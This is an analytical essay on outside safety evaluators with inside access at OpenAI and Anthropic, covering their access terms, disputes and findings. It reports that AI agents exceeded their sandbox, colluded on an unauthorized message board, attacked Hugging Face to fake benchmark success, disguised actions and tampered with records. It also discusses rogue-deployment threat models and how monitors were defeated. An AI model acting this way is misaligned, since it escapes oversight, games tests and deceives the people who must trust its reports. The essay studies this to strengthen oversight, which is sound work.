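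Under an unusual restriction, Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement vouching for it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example tells Apollo about the halfway checkpoint. If the researcher is not on the pre-approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss it properly. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can look for the scores from that checkpoint and for notes on the repair, and publish what it finds, subject to redaction. But if the checkpoint is not among those OpenAI selected, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the researcher's account.

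This rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer publicly for every casual remark they make. A formal statement also commits the company to a claim specific enough to be shown false.

The rule has two drawbacks. A request for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what someone told Apollo, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. Readers will also struggle to interpret a refusal, since OpenAI might decline because the researcher was mistaken, the detail was a trade secret or the detail was damaging. As in Dye's model, the possibility of an innocent explanation makes it easier to withhold damaging information. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by giving a reason for each refusal and showing the board's committee the unconfirmed statement.

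### METR and Goodfire

According to the announcement, METR's agreement covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.) METR will look for misaligned behavior in that run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and evaluation, and examine the monitors' records. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities, so it could follow a suspicion from one checkpoint to the next.

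OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring systems, following METR's stress test earlier in the year.

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyze OpenAI's models and will help with monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's research staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not much of a check on OpenAI's researchers, because its main purpose is to help them.

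### How far this is from an employee's access

None of the parties seems to claim that the agreements give evaluators the same access as employees, and Transluce says that its agreement does not. In its announcement, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources" that its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints, technical documents and discussions with the responsible staff.

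In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

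OpenAI has good reasons not to open all its messages to outside evaluators, since the messages are likely to contain personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety. These reasons justify restricting what evaluators can search, but OpenAI could still open the channels in which staff discuss alerts and incidents. Under the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, an auditor would need to read internal safety communications before offering "high assurance." None of the four agreements comes close to that level.

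### The dispute over Apollo's scope

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He said he was also "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going."

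Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in its memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment." EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo therefore accepted terms it considered too weak, and then found that OpenAI interpreted them even more narrowly.

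The two statements may be less contradictory than they sound. OpenAI's announcement splits Apollo's work into two stages, and the list of promised records applies to the first. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to start small and add more. But even for the first stage, OpenAI promised models and checkpoints in the plural. The announcement also used the word "selected" without specifying who would select, which made this kind of disagreement possible.

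If Meinke's description is accurate, the access could at most partly verify the first of Apollo's four claims, because nobody can establish from one part of one model's training that models have never attempted subversion during internal use.

The breadth of the search matters even for that first claim, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a training run used 1,000 environments (the tasks a model practices on), and five of them rewarded subversion. If Apollo examined 500 at random, it would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of missing all five. If it examined 200 at random, the chance would be about 33% (0.8⁵). If OpenAI picked the 200 itself, Apollo could not calculate the chance.

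Chen's complaint about public pressure deserves some sympathy, since negotiations are harder when one side conducts them on social media. But an evaluator with no legal right of access has few other ways to apply pressure. Apollo had also insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, which is most useful before the final report, while there is still time to widen the search.

The dispute matters beyond this pilot because, by Faisal's account, OpenAI argues that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that outside organizations can do the checking instead. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private firms that developers choose, but its licensed verifiers would at least report any limits on their access, and the official who received those reports could act on them.

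### What happens to staff who talk to evaluators

On October 9, five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

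Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. A company may legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a trustworthy evaluator. It could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

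Whatever the truth, the dismissals may affect the new assessments, because an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, and that one of them links this to conversations with METR, has a reason to say less to an evaluator. The approved list and the attestation rule could make employees more cautious still, since both can alert management to a conversation. Clear written permission to discuss a defined set of subjects would help honest employees stay within the rules and make it harder for a company to dismiss someone for discussing them.

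The Forum's letter does not address this problem. Its fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not cover the employees who speak to them. California's SB 53 protects reports only when they are made to certain people, and outside evaluators are not among them, so a researcher who confided in one might have no protection under that law.

### The agreements against the five conditions

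Transluce does well on independence because it takes no fee and controls its own conclusions, apart from the restrictions on publication. However, OpenAI approves its staff, and the two have not finalized terms for the more complete assessment that Transluce expects to carry out in early 2027. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the next assessment. The prospect of future access can influence an evaluator in much the same way as the prospect of future fees, even if the evaluator refuses payment. Apollo and METR may face the same pressure.

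Goodfire meets this condition least well because its work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might later sell itself to the developer would still have a conflict of interest.

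The program partly meets the condition on variety. It includes four organizations with different methods, and OpenAI let each concentrate on what it does best. But all four work on alignment and safeguards, so the first phase does not cover subjects such as biological misuse or the theft of model weights. They have also largely divided the work between them, so if Transluce misses a weakness in the alignment evaluations, another evaluator is unlikely to be reviewing the same tests.

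Transluce meets more of the condition on openness than one might expect given its publication limits. It has published its terms, will document its working conditions using AEF-1, and can go directly to the board's committee. But it could document its conditions without meeting the standard, and the bar on publishing results about internal-only models conflicts with what the Forum asks. Apollo has a narrower redaction rule but must work around the attestation requirement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on publication and disclosure periods for all four organizations, so OpenAI has at least accepted that the timing of publication needs rules.

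Protection from retaliation is the least developed part of these terms. Transluce's published terms contain no promise against lawsuits and no guarantee of continued access after a critical report. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it still needs money to pay its staff. The Forum suggests funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but donors, an industry levy or a government would have to supply it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address evaluators who might favor the company but don't protect those who have displeased it.

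None of the four agreements meets the condition on access. METR probably comes closest, but only within its one training run, where it can choose what to look for. Apollo's agreement, as written, covers more of the company, but its value depends on how the scope dispute is resolved.

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in help test what evaluators could learn under these terms. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with METR's or Apollo's access might have seen the June 27 alert if the model involved was within the agreed scope, since both agreements include monitoring records. But messages between employees might have been the only records showing why on-call staff let the evaluation continue and that another team had seen the same message board a month earlier. An OpenAI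 safety researcher could have searched Slack for those messages.

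## What outside evaluators with inside access have found

METR has published four assessments from inside AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the earliest, the Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reviews how OpenAI watches the AI agents it uses internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studies the agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Kaufman and Greenblatt work for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

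These four are finished. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November had produced no public findings by early December, so they are so far evidence only about terms of access.

| Assessment | Question | Time | What the team could see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Could a company's agents operate without its knowledge? | February to March 2026 | The most capable internal models, and information on how companies used and monitored them | Incidents that companies had not noticed or shared |
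| OpenAI monitoring review | How much agent activity did OpenAI monitor, and could agents defeat the monitors? | Three weeks, from July 21 | Code, monitor settings, internal documents and about a dozen staff | Changes already under way |
| Hugging Face investigation | What did the agents do, and why? | Six days on site, from July 29 to August 16 | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers | OpenAI's safeguards and its response |
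| Anthropic acceleration assessment | How much is AI speeding up research? | Eleven weeks, from August 12 | Data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and about 15 staff | No unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |

### Agents that might run without permission

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR asked whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

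METR could establish the agents' abilities largely through its own tests. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. To judge whether agents would attempt something harmful, it relied more on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring only to the extent that companies would have noticed such a case and told METR.

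METR also thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed it for hard tasks. METR tested whether they needed it by measuring how models performed without it. But it had to take the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore judged that current models, whose planning is easier to observe, would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

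The reassuring part of METR's conclusion assumes that the company is monitoring its agents. In July, agents at OpenAI used an unauthorized message board for days before the company found evidence that they had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting power, which fits METR's account of what motivates agents. The models had begun using such message boards in May, after the period METR studied, so the assessment was already going out of date when METR published it that month. In its summary, METR mentions no changes that the four companies made in response.

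### OpenAI's repairs

Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid or disable OpenAI's monitoring. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published a shorter account.

OpenAI says it has since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI also said in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These are the clearest changes to follow any of the four assessments. But some improvements were already in progress when the reviewers arrived, so it is hard to know how many OpenAI would have made without the review. A bank supervisor would normally want evidence that a repair worked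 before closing the finding, and a short return visit could provide that evidence here.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on July 8 one of them set up the main message board, which let agents cooperate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part.

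Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark was scored, whereas OpenAI's first account, as The Decoder reported it, was that they had broken in to steal its solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for a way to make the scoring program accept a false success. A company that only guarded the solutions more carefully would leave that motive in place.

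The attack also involved roughly 700 agents, not the one or two that people had earlier believed were responsible (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Both corrections came from the agents' messages and from transcripts that included their raw reasoning. Interviews alone could hardly have produced either one, since OpenAI's staff were still investigating.

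### How the investigators checked their records

The original plan was for two days on site. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is useful for reconstructing an attack, but it cannot show how typical the attackers were of the agents on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues pointed out this kind of gap in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were duplicates of the first set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

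This was a good check on a company's selection. If OpenAI had left out agents that wrote 3% of the messages, the chance that none of the 100 messages came from them would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The check worked because the investigators had two sets of records to compare. It could not reveal agents that communicated only through other channels, although scans of the transcripts suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the messages.

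On the third visit, the investigators also learned that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE," a term that appeared throughout the messages. They had thought it was a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigators had left after the two days first agreed, they might have published that mistake, along with conclusions based on a sample the company had chosen.

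Even complete records were not fully reliable, because the agents had tampered with some of them. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, though the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages. An honest company could therefore give an overseer records that its own AI has changed, which is a reason to keep a second set of logs where agents cannot reach them.

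The investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analyzing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A second analysis by another developer's model would have been useful, if OpenAI had been willing to give that model access to the transcripts.

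OpenAI wrote its own report, drawing partly on the investigators' work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the internal and outside reports came out on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, though a reader could easily assume that they had confirmed it.

### Whether testing the final model could have caught it

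Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident. This argument is strong for the main model involved, because about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. A pre-release evaluation would not have covered that model.

The argument needs some adjustment for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of that model, conducted in partnership with OpenAI and dated June 26, twelve days before the message board appeared. But the attack arose under conditions that an ordinary test of one agent would not reproduce. Many agents could reach one another through shared infrastructure, some had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would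 probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Testing the finished model might therefore have missed the danger even if the model still had the tendency that led to the attack.

The evidence partly supports Apollo's claim that the problem arose earlier in development. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May, and OpenAI has described this happening in training. The investigation did not cover how training produced the tendency. An evaluator with access to training transcripts in May and permission to talk to those researchers might have had two months' warning.

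### How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure, an index based on benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

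The estimate depends heavily on the method of calculation. Reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

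Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models rules out that reading and raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. The finding also went against what some of the outsiders expected, which makes it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

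However, METR worked from Anthropic's figures and could not freely test the unreleased models, so a mistake in the company's benchmark results could have affected the estimate.

Readers outside Anthropic can check even less. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, much as a board relies on management's. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

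### What Anthropic had said about its own speedup

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2 so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

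The public statement was defensible, but it presented an uncertain, borderline estimate as a definite position. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without the private version, METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing about the threshold.

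In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's previous report on the subject, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty estimating how much AI helps them. The later assessment could also draw on interviews and internal performance data.

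News reports again left out some of the uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the restriction to well-defined tasks in its opening summary. NPR reported that the assessment has led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any change in its practices in response.

### Records, staff and independent tests

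The main findings relied on different kinds of evidence, and outsiders could repeat only some of the work.

| Finding | Company records | Staff | Evaluators' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Incident reports and information on internal use | Supporting information from the companies | Essential: benchmarks and challenge tasks |
| OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses | Essential: code and monitor settings | Technical interviews | A stress test of the system |
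| The agents wanted to learn how the benchmark was scored | Essential: messages and raw reasoning | Explained how OpenAI had assembled the data | Tracing and sampling of the records |
| Unauthorized message boards went back to at least May | Outside the investigation's scope | Essential: several researchers' accounts | None |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | Essential: scores for internal models | Helped METR interpret the data | New calculations from Anthropic's figures |

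Records were essential to three of the five findings, and interviews alone seldom settled a question. But staff could tell investigators about matters that the investigators had not been asked to examine, such as the message boards in May. An evaluator with only the July records, however complete, would not have learned about those boards.

### Volunteers, negotiated questions and one main evaluator

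Every company in these assessments agreed to take part. METR's model evaluations have also mostly relied on cooperation. The developer was a partner in 12 of the 15 evaluations METR lists, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline, so the four assessments may make the industry look better than it is. However, they include many unfavorable findings, which suggests that companies sometimes agree even when they don't expect praise.

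The choice of questions may be a bigger problem. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had requested one of them, whether the benchmark itself contributed to the agents' behavior, and the investigators found that it did, which is useful to know. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, so no outsider has independently assessed why on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on June 27, which a board or regulator would probably most want to know.

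Evaluators also need companies to invite them back. METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepts access and free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, but it shows that evaluators can feel pressure to please developers even when they are unpaid.

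METR was involved in all four assessments, so a weakness in its methods could affect every one. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings, but no second team has examined the evidence used in these assessments. In the laboratory auditing games, researchers knew which flaws they had planted and could count the ones that auditors missed. Nobody has a list of the actual problems at OpenAI or Anthropic to check against, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that kept evaluators out. The assessments show that outsiders with inside access can find important facts and correct a company's account, but not what share of the problems they find or how often companies fix them as a result.
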